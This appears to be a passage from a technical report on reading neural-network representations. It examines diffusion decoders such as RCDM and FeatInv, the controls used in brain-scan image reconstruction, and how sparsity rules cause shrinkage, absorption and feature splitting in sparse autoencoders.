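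Another approach keeps an existing diffusion model frozen and computes the second term as a gradient at each step. Computing the exact term takes too much computation, so practical methods approximate it and multiply it by a strength λ. Burns and Fridovich-Keil found that a poorly chosen strength can produce pictures that fit the prior but contradict the measurement, or the reverse. Xu and colleagues got good pictures from Diffusion Posterior Sampling only at the strongest of four settings, where they also found that the pictures varied little. *Beyond Hierarchical Alignment* treats guided diffusion as a stronger image prior than pixel optimisation or the deep image prior.

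Sereyjol-Garros, Kirby and colleagues (2026), in *REPA-G*, guide a frozen model by comparing the target with the model's own internal features, which training had aligned with DINOv2, an image encoder that learned without labels. A full map of patch features and a large λ gave pictures close to the original photograph, while averaged features or a small λ gave more varied ones. The method depends on this alignment. When they guided an ordinary model with its own unaligned features, the pictures had a DINOv2 similarity of only 0.27 to the original, compared with 0.85 for an aligned model.

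The third approach feeds the representation into a pretrained text-to-image model through a small added network. *Structured Visual Landscape* (2026), for example, inserts a 1,024-number CLIP vector into a frozen copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The generator's prior can usually influence the image more in this approach than in the others, because the generator can already produce convincing pictures from a text prompt alone. *Structured Visual Landscape* also gives the generator a starting image, so a detail in the result may come from that image rather than the vector.

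### What guidance does to variety

Many diffusion decoders exaggerate the effect of the representation to get clearer pictures. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, trained a decoder for CLIP vectors and set the vector to zero 10% of the time. The same network therefore learned to predict noise both with and without h. Classifier-free guidance combines the two predictions:

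ε̂ = ε(x_t) + w[ε(x_t, h) − ε(x_t)].

At w = 1 this is the ordinary prediction, and a larger w exaggerates the difference that h makes. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) describes the result as approximate sampling from a sharpened distribution, p(x)p(h|x)ʷ in this notation. In the example of red and green objects, if we treat colour as the only property of the image, guidance has the following effect.

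| Guidance w | Green-to-red odds | Green among samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 4 : 9 | 31% |
| 2 | 16 : 9 | 64% |
| 4 | 256 : 9 | 97% |

At w = 2 most samples are green, although the encoder and the training data have not changed. At w = 4 almost all the samples agree, but h is no more informative.

Real samplers follow this formula only roughly, but the loss of variety is well documented. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) reports that raising the guidance weight from 3.5 to 7.5 in Stable Diffusion 1.4 lowered recall and another measure of diversity. According to *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025), strong guidance reduces large-scale variety when applied early in sampling and variety in fine detail when applied late. *Guidance as Variance Matching* (2026) suggests that variety falls because the network makes similar errors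 on similar noisy images, and guidance amplifies these errors until neighbouring samples all become the same kind of picture.

Recall over a large set of pictures can fail to reveal this problem. Sereyjol-Garros and colleagues found that a larger λ did not reduce recall when the pictures came from many different photographs. Pictures from any single photograph became more alike, but the differences between photographs supplied enough variety to keep recall from falling.

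### RCDM and repeated sampling

*High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* (Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent, 2021) introduced the use of diffusion models to read a representation by repeated sampling. Its decoder, RCDM, is a diffusion model trained from the start on representations. In the main experiment, the encoder was a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet photographs without labels, using a method called DINO. The encoder's representation is a vector of 2,048 numbers, averaged over all positions in the image. RCDM reduces this vector to 512 numbers and uses them to adjust the activations in every block of its own network. It uses no class labels or guidance from a classifier.

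The researchers generated several pictures from the same vector, each starting from different noise. They treated features that stayed the same across the pictures as encoded in the vector, and features that varied greatly as not encoded.

The rule makes sense only if the pictures match the vector, so they ran a form of the re-encoding check. For each picture, they ranked the ImageNet validation photographs by how close their representations were to the picture's, and recorded the rank of the original. The mean reciprocal rank is the average of one divided by this rank, so a perfect score is 1.

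| Encoder's training | Mean rank | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Barlow Twins | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| SwAV | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| SimCLR | 1.16 | 0.97 |
| Supervised, with labels | 5.65 | 0.69 |

These are strong results, since there were 50,000 photographs to choose from. But a rank of 1 means only that no other photograph was closer, and the match may still be inexact. The ranks are also hard to compare across encoders. Supervised training pushes photographs of the same class together, so a small error can move the original down several places.

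Bordes and colleagues used the rule to study the projector, a small network added on top of the main network, or backbone, during self-supervised training and usually discarded afterwards. Training rewards the projector for giving similar outputs for altered versions of the same photograph. Pictures decoded from the backbone all kept the animal's pose and size, while those from the projector varied much more. The researchers concluded that the projector, not the backbone, learns to ignore the alterations. A simple classifier supported this, reaching 69–75% accuracy on the backbones and only 61–65% on the projectors. Barlow Twins was a partial exception, as its projector and backbone gave similar pictures. Its projector outputs 8,192 numbers, compared with 256 for DINO's, so size may be part of the explanation.

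They also altered the photograph and checked whether the samples changed to match. The backbone vectors kept an object's scale, the background's colours, and whether the photograph was grey or in colour, but not small vertical shifts. This is better evidence than constancy across samples alone, because a fixed preference in the prior cannot explain both grey samples from a grey photograph and coloured samples from the original.

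The method can also help diagnose a faulty encoder. One network, trained on photographs altered only by cropping, reached 95% accuracy on those photographs but about 20% on new ones. Samples for a guitar had the right colours but not the guitar's shape, which suggested that the network had learned mainly colour and texture.

Another comparison used RCDM to decode photographs of a dog and of the Earth from three versions of ResNet50: one trained with DINO, one trained with labels, and one with random weights. The pictures from the supervised version suggested that it ignored backgrounds. The untrained version is a useful baseline for what training adds, but its vectors still carry information, because random weights produce different vectors for different photographs and RCDM can learn to use those differences. A null-signal control would give the decoder shuffled vectors unrelated to the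 photographs.

Finally, they compared RCDM with IC-GAN, a GAN that takes a representation as input. IC-GAN is trained to produce images like any of the original's nearest neighbours (up to 50), whereas RCDM is trained to recover the original. Given the same SwAV vectors, IC-GAN's pictures varied more, and their representations were much further from the target. A reader who applied the rule to IC-GAN would conclude that the vector held much less information, even though the extra variety came from the decoder's training.

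### When the reading rule fails

A feature can stay constant across samples because of the decoder's prior, even if the vector does not encode it. If 90% of the training objects are red and a vector contains no information about colour, ten independent samples still have a 35% chance of all being red. If 99% are red, the chance is 90%. Strong guidance also makes samples agree on features that the vector does not encode.

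Variation between samples can also mislead. The vector h in the earlier example multiplies the odds of green by four, but ten samples of it will include both colours about 97% of the time. Someone applying the rule strictly would conclude that h doesn't encode colour. It would be better to compare the proportions of each colour with those for other vectors, because information in a vector can shift the probabilities without determining the colour.

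A feature can also vary because the decoder cannot use the information the vector contains about it. Bordes and colleagues found that an RCDM trained on ImageNet photographs poorly reconstructed colour-coded maps of street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, in which each colour marks a type of object. When they trained another RCDM on such maps, without changing the DINO encoder, its pictures almost matched the originals, which shows that the vectors already contained the information.

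The starting noise may also supply information. Ramesh and colleagues applied a similar rule to CLIP vectors, but started from noise calculated by running the decoder backwards on the original photograph. With no further randomness, this noise and the vector together reproduce the photograph. If the sampler adds only a little randomness, a feature that stays the same across samples may come from the noise rather than from CLIP.

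For a picture of an apple with the word "iPod" placed over it, CLIP gave the label "iPod" a probability of 99.98% and "Granny Smith" 0.02%. The diffusion decoder's variations of the picture still showed apples and never iPods. CLIP's vector may well encode the apple even though the top label doesn't reflect it, but a test that started the decoder from noise unrelated to the picture would be more convincing.

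### FeatInv and the spatial feature map

Averaging activations over positions removes spatial information before the decoder receives the result. For example, activations of 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 1 have the same average. A network can still encode some of the layout in other channels, which may be why pose survived in the DINO vectors, but much of it can be lost.

*FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) decodes the whole grid, which for ResNet50 has 7 × 7 positions with 2,048 numbers each. It enlarges the grid and passes it to a ControlNet, a trainable copy of parts of a diffusion model that adds its output to the frozen original. The frozen model is MiniSD, a small version of Stable Diffusion, and it always receives the same prompt, which asks for a high-quality, detailed and professional image.

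One experiment decoded 10,000 photographs from the last layer before averaging, and a second decoded them from the averaged vector copied to every position. Each decoded picture was re-encoded and compared with the original at each grid position. Both experiments also measured how often the network gave the original and the decoded picture the same top label.

| Encoder and input | Cosine similarity | Same top label | FID |
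|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, full grid | 0.40 | 63% | 12.3 |
| ConvNeXt, full grid | 0.61 | 76% | 7.1 |
| SwinV2, full grid | 0.57 | 81% | 11.6 |
| ResNet50, average | 0.09 | 22% | 26.4 |
| ConvNeXt, average | 0.18 | 18% | 31.0 |
| SwinV2, average | 0.14 | 23% | 36.2 |

With the full grid, pictures from ConvNeXt and SwinV2 kept the original's layout, colours and much fine detail. ResNet50's pictures kept the layout but matched colours and textures less closely. With averaged vectors, the pictures often showed the right general subject but arranged it differently from the original. Neukirch and colleagues conclude that averaged vectors are too coarse for many uses.

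FeatInv shows the value of spatial information, but it overstates how much averaging removes. The table's similarity score penalises an object in the wrong place, even if the average is correct. The labels are better evidence because these networks choose a label from the average alone. Any picture that reproduced the average exactly would get the original label, so the low label scores must come from the decoder. RCDM did much better with averaged vectors from a supervised ResNet50, where the original image's mean rank was 5.65 out of 50,000.

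A matching label is also weak evidence that a picture preserves the rest of the grid. When the researchers gave MiniSD only the name of a class and its broader category, ResNet50 recognised the class 68% of the time, slightly more often than FeatInv's pictures kept the original label.

The guidance setting also affected the pictures. The researchers used guidance values of 1.75 for the full grid and 8 for the average because these gave the best FID. On the full grid, stronger guidance produced more saturated colours and distorted shapes, which a reader could mistake for features of the encoder. Pictures decoded from the average needed strong guidance to look natural. When the researchers decoded artworks, content survived better than style. Given the Cityscapes result, the encoder may not be the cause.

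FeatInv is more persuasive when it compares two pictures made from the same starting noise. For photographs of indigo buntings, the researchers reduced one component of ConvNeXt's grid to a quarter of its strength, decoded the original and weakened grids five times each, and took the median difference at each pixel. Three components corresponded roughly to the sky, the bird's head and breast, and the branches. Using the same noise removes most of the random variation, but a weakened grid may be unlike anything in the decoder's training data.

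### More detail from the same features

Perera and colleagues' comparison shows how much of the variation in FeatInv's pictures may come from the decoder. They retrained FeatInv alongside their own method, which uses the features twice. First, a network uses them to predict an average image and the uncertainty around it in an autoencoder's compressed space. The sampler then starts from a random draw from that prediction, and the features guide every later step.

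On ConvNeXt, FeatInv's pictures were about twice as far from the originals as the newer decoder's on LPIPS, a measure of visual difference (0.346 compared with 0.171). Both decoders received the same features, so the features contained the details that only the newer one recovered. LPIPS rose only to 0.179 when the researchers replaced their own conditioning layers with a ControlNet, and to 0.197 when they started from ordinary noise, so neither choice alone explains the gap.

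The predicted uncertainty is an alternative to judging variety by eye, and gives a number for every part of the compressed image. That number still depends on both the encoder and the decoder, because any error in the predicted average increases it.

They also compressed ConvNeXt's features heavily and retrained the decoders on the compressed features. The network's accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points, but the new method's LPIPS doubled to 0.353, so its pictures were much less faithful to the originals. The pictures' FID was 10.3, not far above FeatInv's 8.7 with uncompressed features, so the loss of information would be hard to notice from the pictures alone.

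## One representation seen through several image decoders

Some of the most useful comparisons of image decoders come from neuroscience, where researchers try to reconstruct what a person is looking at from a recording of brain activity. The recordings are noisy, so the decoder's prior can strongly affect the reconstruction, and the researchers can check the result against the image the person saw.

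### From brain scan to picture

Shirakawa and colleagues divide these systems into a translator, latent features and a generator. The translator, often a linear regression, predicts the image's latent features from brain activity. These features are usually the activations of an existing network. The generator, which is the decoder in this report's sense, then turns the predicted features into a picture. Its input is a noisy estimate of the representation that the real image would have produced.

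They compared three systems, all applied to fMRI scans, which track brain activity through changes in blood oxygen.

| System | Features predicted from the scan | Generator |
|---|---|---|
| StableDiffusionReconstruction, by Takagi and Nishimoto | VAE code, CLIP text features | Stable Diffusion |
| Brain-Diffuser, by Ozcelik and VanRullen | VAE code, CLIP text and image features | Versatile Diffusion |
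| iCNN, by Shen and colleagues | VGG19 activations | Search for an image with matching activations |

The first two systems decode the VAE code into a rough image, which a diffusion model then redraws, guided by the CLIP features. The text features come from captions during training, but at test time the translator has to predict them from the scan. iCNN searches the outputs of a pretrained image generator, so it has a learned prior too, but it keeps adjusting the picture until the picture's VGG19 activations fit the predicted ones.

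The systems performed similarly on one dataset and very differently on another. The Natural Scenes Dataset has about 30,000 recordings per person, made while people looked at everyday photographs. Brain-Diffuser's pictures captured most of the layout and subject matter, StableDiffusionReconstruction's captured the subject, and iCNN's showed the objects' main structures. The second dataset, Deeprecon, has about 8,000 recordings per person. Its test photographs come from categories absent from the training set, and its test images also include artificial ones such as simple geometric shapes. On Deeprecon, the two diffusion systems still produced realistic pictures, but these resembled the originals much less. Even when the original was a plain shape, they produced a realistic image that looked very different. iCNN's pictures remained faithful to the originals on both datasets.

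The comparison covered one participant per dataset, and Shirakawa and colleagues judged the pictures mainly by eye. Two of the researchers had helped to develop iCNN and collect Deeprecon. The systems use different features and different generators, so the comparison cannot show how much of the failure comes from the generator.

### How the translator narrows the choice

Part of the failure occurs before the generator receives any input. When Shirakawa and colleagues mapped the CLIP text features of the Natural Scenes Dataset, they found only about 40 clusters, and a single word such as "giraffe" or "tennis" could describe most of them. The test images fell into the same clusters as the training images, and often closely matched a training image in both subject and layout.

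A linear regression trained on such data has a limited range of outputs. Its prediction for a new scan is always a weighted sum of the feature vectors in the training set:

ŷ = Σᵢ mᵢ yᵢ,

where yᵢ is the feature vector of training image i and the weight mᵢ depends on the scan. Suppose that three features stand for giraffes, aeroplanes and triangles, and that the training images show only giraffes, (1, 0, 0), and aeroplanes, (0, 1, 0). Every prediction then has the form (m₁, m₂, 0). Whatever the person sees, the triangle feature stays at zero, and the generator draws something from the giraffes and aeroplanes that remain. Shirakawa and colleagues call this output dimension collapse. They expect nonlinear translators to suffer from it too, perhaps more severely.

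They tested the translator without generating any images. For each test image, they checked whether the predicted features were closer to that image's true features than to those of any of the 8,859 training images. This almost never happened with CLIP features, but it happened moderately often with features from VGG19's intermediate layers. They then removed one cluster at a time from the training set and tried to identify images from the removed cluster. For many clusters, the translator never succeeded, although it did much better with an equally small training set that still included the cluster.

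More varied training images can solve the problem. In a simulation with a fixed amount of data, a translator trained on few clusters could not identify a new cluster, but one trained on enough clusters identified new ones as reliably as familiar ones. The number of clusters needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of feature dimensions, so the training images do not have to cover the whole space of possible images.

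### The null-signal control

A null-signal control runs the same system on input that carries no information about the image. Takagi and Nishimoto had generated five pictures for each test image and presented the one most similar to the original. To see what this selection contributed, Shirakawa and colleagues shuffled the values of each voxel (a small volume of the brain) across the test images. This kept each voxel's range of activity but destroyed its connection to what the person saw. They ran the shuffled data through the whole system, kept the best of five pictures, and still obtained convincing matches.

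The selection step supplied the missing information, and the narrow range of the translator's outputs made a lucky match more likely. The paper gives examples but no success rate, so it is unclear how often shuffled data produce a convincing picture. The criticism of selection applies to only one of the two diffusion systems, Takagi and Nishimoto's, because Ozcelik and VanRullen did not choose pictures this way. In a later report, Takagi and Nishimoto used a fairer procedure and showed three randomly chosen pictures out of the five.

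A picture's realism used to be better evidence that it was faithful to what the person saw. Shirakawa and colleagues explain the change with Bayes' rule. Suppose that a fifth of a system's pictures are faithful, and that all the faithful ones look realistic. If only 5% of the unfaithful pictures look realistic, a realistic picture has an 83% chance of being faithful. With a modern generator, perhaps 95% of the unfaithful ones look realistic, and the chance falls to 21%. That is barely higher than the 20% chance for any of the system's pictures, so realism is now almost worthless as evidence, even though the system is as accurate as before.

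A null-signal control also gives a baseline for numerical scores. In *Beyond Hierarchical Alignment*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reconstructed images from EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp. They swapped the predicted features among 200 test images, so that every picture came from the recording of a different image. The table compares the swapped pictures with the ordinary ones on pixel correlation, structural similarity (SSIM) and CLIP identification. CLIP identification is the share of wrong images whose CLIP similarity to the picture is lower than the right image's, so guessing gives 0.5.

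| Measure | Own recording | Another image's recording |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel correlation | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| SSIM | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| CLIP identification | 0.83 | 0.49 |

The system reaches an SSIM of 0.40 without any information about the right image, and 0.45 with the recording is only a small improvement. CLIP identification falls to chance without that information, so the pictures depend on the recording.

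The problem is worse for imagined images, which produce a weaker signal. Zhang and colleagues explain that brain activity relates to image features differently when people imagine an image than when they see one, which can make a decoder trained on seen images default to what is typical of a category. Its pictures may still score well because the category is right. Zhang and colleagues propose measuring how much the score depends on the brain signal, with a control that swaps recordings within a category. For example, swapping the brain recordings for two giraffe images could show whether anything beyond "giraffe" came from the brain. The researchers have not yet validated the measure on independent data.

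They also compiled published results from tests of five decoders in which people chose the image that matched a reconstruction. Accuracy was 5.9 to 26.1 percentage points lower for imagined images than for seen ones, and the decoders ranked in a different order. These results give reason to doubt that the best decoder for a strong signal will also be best for a weak one, although they do not come from a controlled comparison.

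### The recovery check

In the recovery check, Shirakawa and colleagues bypassed the translator and gave each generator the true features of the test image, as if the translation from brain activity had been perfect. The two diffusion systems produced pictures with the right subject but a different appearance, while iCNN's pictures closely resembled the originals. Better scans or a better translator therefore could not have made the diffusion pictures faithful.

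They also tested the parts of Brain-Diffuser separately. Its VAE code alone gave pictures very similar to the originals, but the diffusion model guided by CLIP features did not. In the full system, the VAE supplies the starting image, so the diffusion stage apparently erased correct details and invented others in their place.

Shirakawa and colleagues conclude that high-level and text features are a poor basis for reconstruction. The check supports this for CLIP features combined with these generators, but it cannot show how much of the missing appearance information was absent from the CLIP features and how much the generators did not use. Shirakawa and colleagues still consider the pictures useful for illustrating decoded meaning, as long as they are not presented as reconstructions. They do not criticize diffusion models in general, and they cite a study that reconstructed illusions using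 a diffusion model with purely visual features.

### One set of features, three priors

A cleaner test keeps the features fixed and changes only the decoder. Shirakawa and colleagues inverted the activations of the 19-layer network VGG19 with three decoders. A pixel search with a smoothness penalty recovered the image reasonably well up to about layer 11. The deep image prior, an untrained generator whose structure favours natural-looking images, did so up to layer 13, and a generator trained on photographs up to layer 15.

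The pixel search's failure at layer 13 therefore did not mean that the layer had discarded the image. The success at layer 15 is harder to interpret, because a generator trained on photographs can fill in plausible details by itself, though plausible details alone would not be enough to match the particular original. The demonstration used only three images, again judged by eye.

Li and colleagues ran a similar test on features predicted from EEG. Their system predicts the features that several vision models would compute for the image a person is seeing. They searched for images that matched these predictions in three ways:

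- by changing the pixels directly, with no explicit penalty on the image;
- by using the deep image prior;
- by guiding a diffusion model trained on ImageNet photographs.

Stronger priors made the pictures more plausible, but could change an object's identity or pose, or the layout of the scene. Someone choosing among the three sets by eye would probably prefer the diffusion pictures, even where the diffusion model had changed the object.

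Elsewhere in the paper, Li and colleagues emphasise what the stronger priors preserved. A dalmatian came out striped, which they take as a sign that the generator was following the EEG prediction rather than restoring the original photograph. Both descriptions could be true, since a prior may keep a striking error in the features while changing details the features don't determine. Re-encoding each picture would help separate the two effects. If a picture with a changed pose matched the features as closely as one with the original pose, the features had not determined the pose.

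The four qualitative examples, a croissant, a dalmatian, an orange and a sailboat, all use EEG from one participant, averaged over 80 viewings of each image. Li and colleagues chose them from eight images that their system had already identified correctly, favouring those that a separate vision model's features could reproduce well, but they kept the failed EEG inversions. The three methods also differ in more than their priors. The pixel search compares random crops with the target, the deep image prior compares the whole image, and the diffusion method uses 64 crops, a different distance measure and a smoothness penalty.

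Another experiment kept the deep image prior fixed and used features from different models. OpenCLIP's features produced recognisable parts of objects, DFN's and MAE's produced colour and texture, and DINOv2's produced contours. The prior alone cannot explain these differences, because it was the same each time, but they may partly reflect which features it renders well.

### Raising the generation strength

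For their main reconstructions, Li and colleagues used a frozen diffusion model with two inputs predicted from EEG. The spatial input, a VAE code, specifies the image's layout and colours. The semantic input, a vector of OpenCLIP features, mainly conveys the image's subject. A strength setting from 0 to 1 controls how far the diffusion model can depart from the spatial input. At 0, the system only decodes the VAE code. At 1, it starts from pure noise and uses only the semantic input. In between, it adds noise to the VAE code and runs the last few denoising steps.

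One version of the EEG network was trained to predict OpenCLIP's features alone, and the other to predict a combination of several models' features. In the OpenCLIP version, raising the strength from 0 to 1 lowered the average pixel correlation over ten participants from 0.333 to 0.189 and raised CLIP identification from 0.514 to 0.839. The combined version was measured at five settings.

| Strength | Denoising steps | Pixel correlation | CLIP identification |
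|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.338 | 0.514 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.377 | 0.751 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.333 | 0.822 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.278 | 0.830 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.189 | 0.827 |

Every row used the same brain data and predicted features. From the first row alone, the recording would seem to contain almost nothing about the subject of the image. The last row shows the subject much more clearly but loses much of the pixel match. A single denoising step improved both scores, so one does not always fall as the other rises.

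Raising the strength gives the prior more influence but also replaces the spatial input with the semantic one, so the table does not isolate the effect of the prior. In Li and colleagues' recovery check, the true VAE code at strength 0 gave a pixel correlation of 0.997 and perfect identification, so the poor identification in the first row comes from errors in the code predicted from EEG. True OpenCLIP features at strength 1 gave almost perfect identification but a pixel correlation of only 0.288, so even a perfect semantic prediction would lose most of the match in pixels.

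The published control swapped both inputs together, so it cannot separate these effects. A sweep with the right spatial input and another image's semantic input would help. If identification still rose, the diffusion model would be making the spatial input easier to recognise. If it stayed near chance, the improvement in the table must come from the semantic input.

The identification scores also sound more precise than they are. Shirakawa and colleagues consider a test set with k equally common categories and a decoder that conveys only the category. It does no better than chance between two images of the same category, and is right with probability q when the categories differ. For a large test set, its expected score is

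0.5/k + (1 − 1/k)q.

Perfect separation of two categories gives a score of 0.75. Three categories give 0.833, about the same as the best scores in the table, and six give 0.917, slightly above the 0.909 that Li and colleagues list for Brain-Diffuser on the Natural Scenes Dataset. The scores alone therefore cannot rule out that either system recovers only a category, though they don't show that it does. Shirakawa and colleagues saw a case of this when they removed whole clusters from the training set. The translator often scored above chance in pairwise comparisons even when it failed completely to identify the cluster.

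### When the picture fails

A decoder's failure to recover an image is also weak evidence that the vector lacks the information. *Readout Representation* defines what a vector represents as whatever a chosen readout procedure recovers from it, so the content depends on the decoder as well as the vector. The paper's search often recovered a single colour from CLIP's activations. Under this definition, that colour is what the activations represented for that procedure, although they clearly encode much more.

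Inversion can also recover accurate pictures from badly damaged features. The same paper added noise to the features of 64 photographs before inverting them. In VGG19's lower layers, features whose correlation with the originals had dropped to 0.3 still gave pictures that correlated at 0.9 or more with the photographs. Lower to middle layers of DINOv2 and lower layers of CLIP showed a similar pattern. Recovery was much less tolerant of noise added directly to the pixels, without a network, so the deep image prior alone does not explain the result. The paper attributes the result largely to redundancy, since these layers have many more dimensions than natural images seem to need. The result also means that an accurate picture does not guarantee accurate features.

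When the input was random noise, the measured tolerance was zero at every layer of VGG19. The paper links this to what the network has learned to represent well. If the search used the deep image prior, though, the decoder could be partly responsible, because this prior resists producing noise even when a noisy image would match the features.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues show that more informative features can produce worse pictures. They trained two versions of their EEG network to predict OpenCLIP features, using the same data and design. The first version mainly minimised the squared difference from the true features. The second used a contrastive objective, which rewards a prediction for being closer to the right image's features than to those of other images. The contrastive version picked the right image out of 200 candidates 30.05% of the time, compared with 21.10% for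 the first version. But when the same frozen generator drew pictures from the predictions, CLIP identification was 0.754 for the contrastive version and 0.838 for the first.

Li and colleagues explain that the contrastive objective constrains only the direction of a prediction relative to other images. Minimising the squared difference also keeps the prediction close to the feature values the generator learned to use. A researcher who compared the two networks only by their pictures would have picked the one worse at identifying the image.

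## How sparsity rules determine the features a dictionary finds

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has a strong bias because a rule limits how many latents can be active at once. This rule serves much of the same purpose as the prior in an image decoder, although an SAE never has to fill in a background or a pose.

### From a vector to a list of latents

An SAE has a small encoder and decoder of its own, both separate from the network under study. For a representation h, it computes

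v = W(h − b) + c,

z = σ(v),

ĥ = b + Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ.

The matrix W gives every latent a score, and the function σ turns the scores into activations, most of them zero. The reconstruction ĥ adds up the latents' directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its activation. The offsets b and c are learned. Training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λS(z),

where S is a penalty on activity and λ is its weight.

The dictionary usually has many more directions than h has numbers, because networks seem to encode more concepts than they have dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, they do this by giving concepts overlapping directions and using only a few at a time. But with so many directions, infinitely many combinations can add up to the same vector, just as many images can share one representation. The sparsity rule determines which combination the SAE returns. There are four common rules:

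- An L1 SAE replaces negative scores with zero (the ReLU function), and its penalty is the sum of the activations.
- A TopK SAE keeps the k highest scores if they are positive and sets the rest to zero. It needs no penalty.
- A BatchTopK SAE keeps the k × n highest scores across a batch of n inputs, so some inputs get more active latents than others. After training, it switches to one fixed threshold for all latents.
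- A JumpReLU SAE leaves a score unchanged if it exceeds that latent's learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Its penalty typically counts the active latents.

Suppose four latents have scores of 3.0, 1.2, 0.4 and −0.5 for one input, and 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and −1.0 for another. The sparsity rules then give different lists of active latents.

| Rule | Activations for input 1 | Activations for input 2 |
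|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3.0, 1.2, 0.4, 0 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 3.0, 1.2, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0.3, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK, k = 2 | 3.0, 1.2, 0.4, 0 | 0.9, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.5 | 3.0, 1.2, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0, 0, 0 |

In practice the differences go deeper, because each rule also affects which directions the SAE learns.

### How the L1 penalty shrinks and deletes features

Suppose that a representation contains one feature of strength s, and the SAE has already learned its direction. With λ = 0.4, the best activation z minimises

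(s − z)² + 0.4z, with z ≥ 0.

The slope, −2(s − z) + 0.4, is zero at z = s − 0.2, so a feature of strength 1 shrinks to 0.8 and any feature weaker than 0.2 disappears. In general, the penalty subtracts λ/2 from every activation. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of λ = 1, where a feature of strength 1 comes out as ½ even though the SAE could reconstruct it perfectly.

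"Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders" proposes a design that separates choosing which latents are active from estimating how strong they are, and penalises only the choice. In language models with up to 7 billion parameters, it needed about half as many active latents as a standard sparse autoencoder for a comparable reconstruction. Because the two steps share most of their weights, the design is equivalent to a JumpReLU encoder.

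A penalty on the number of active latents avoids shrinkage but still deletes weak features. If the penalty is 0.04 per active latent and leaving out a feature of strength s adds s² to the reconstruction error, the SAE again drops every feature weaker than 0.2, but a feature of strength 1 stays at 1. TopK keeps only the k largest latents, so whether a feature is kept depends on its rank. A feature of strength 0.5 may be kept for a simple input and dropped for a complicated one, even though the network encodes it equally strongly in both.

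Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured shrinkage in a small artificial network with known features. After training, Bal kept each SAE's choice of active latents and refitted only their strengths. The L1 SAE's activations rose by 22.5%, while those of a TopK SAE changed by 0.05%. Refitting recovered most of the reconstruction quality the L1 SAE had lost, but it cannot restore a feature that the penalty deleted. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also found that rescaling is only a partial remedy, because the penalty can distort the learned directions too.

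### Absorption

The sparsity rule can hide even a strong feature if another feature implies it. For example, suppose feature A is "starts with S" and feature B is the word "short", so B occurs only with A. Their directions, a and b, are orthogonal unit vectors. Half the inputs contain A alone, with h = a, and half contain both, with h = a + b.

| Dictionary | Latents active for A alone | Latents active for A and B | Average |
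|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| {a, a + b} | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, so the choice depends on the sparsity rule, which favours {a, a + b}. In that dictionary, the A latent is inactive whenever B is present. The SAE's encoder can achieve this by taking the input's dot product with a − b to compute the A latent, which gives 1 for a and 0 for a + b. A researcher would see a latent that responds to words starting with S, except "short".

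In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect and proved that it lowers the L1 loss. They also describe a continuous path from the clean dictionary to the absorbed one. Every dictionary along this path reconstructs the inputs perfectly, and the penalty falls steadily, so training can move gradually from one to the other. Their proof allows the combined direction a + b to be longer than 1. Standard L1 SAEs require directions of length 1, so the combined latent needs an activation of √2. Absorption then still lowers the average penalty from 1.5, but to 1.21 rather than 1.

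The "short" example comes from Chanin and colleagues' study of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. The study used a public set of SAEs called Gemma Scope. In one early layer, a latent seemed to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score was 0.81 out of 1. F1 combines the share of a latent's detections that are right with the share of cases it catches. But the latent did not activate on "short", although a simple classifier could read the first letter from the same activations and the model could spell the word.

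A different latent, which responded to variants of "short", was active instead. Its direction was about a fifth as well aligned with the classifier's "starts with S" direction as the main latent's, but it was about five times as active, so it supplied a similar amount of that feature. Setting it to zero reduced the model's preference for the answer "S" far more than removing any other latent did. This effect disappeared when the "starts with S" component was first removed from the latent's direction. The model was therefore using the feature, and the SAE had preserved it in the reconstruction, but through a latent whose label did not mention it. Comparing the reconstruction with the original vector would not reveal the problem.

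Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Wider dictionaries and fewer active latents made it more common. It also occurred with TopK, which has no sparsity penalty to reduce, presumably because merging two features lets another latent be active. Their measure probably understates the problem, since it counts only cases where none of the main latents activates and a single other latent clearly takes their place.

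Absorption can also be partial. In an artificial dataset where feature B occurred without feature A 5% of the time, the latent for A stayed active when both features were present, but at 0.67 instead of 1.

### Feature splitting has no natural end

Larger dictionaries often replace a general latent with several specific ones, which is called feature splitting. For example, a latent for mathematics might be replaced by latents for geometry and topology. In Gemma Scope, Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for words starting with uppercase L and words starting with lowercase l. Such splits are fairly harmless because the pieces are easy to recognise and combine. But absorption leaves exceptions that a reader wouldn't expect from a latent's strongest examples.

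*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that splitting and absorption follow from the L1 objective. An optimal dictionary cannot contain one latent that turns on only while another is active, so it cannot have a "dog" latent and a "labrador" latent that both turn on whenever a labrador appears. Splitting replaces the "dog" latent with one for each breed, while absorption narrows it to dogs other than labradors. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that hierarchies create stable points where training can settle into an absorbed solution.

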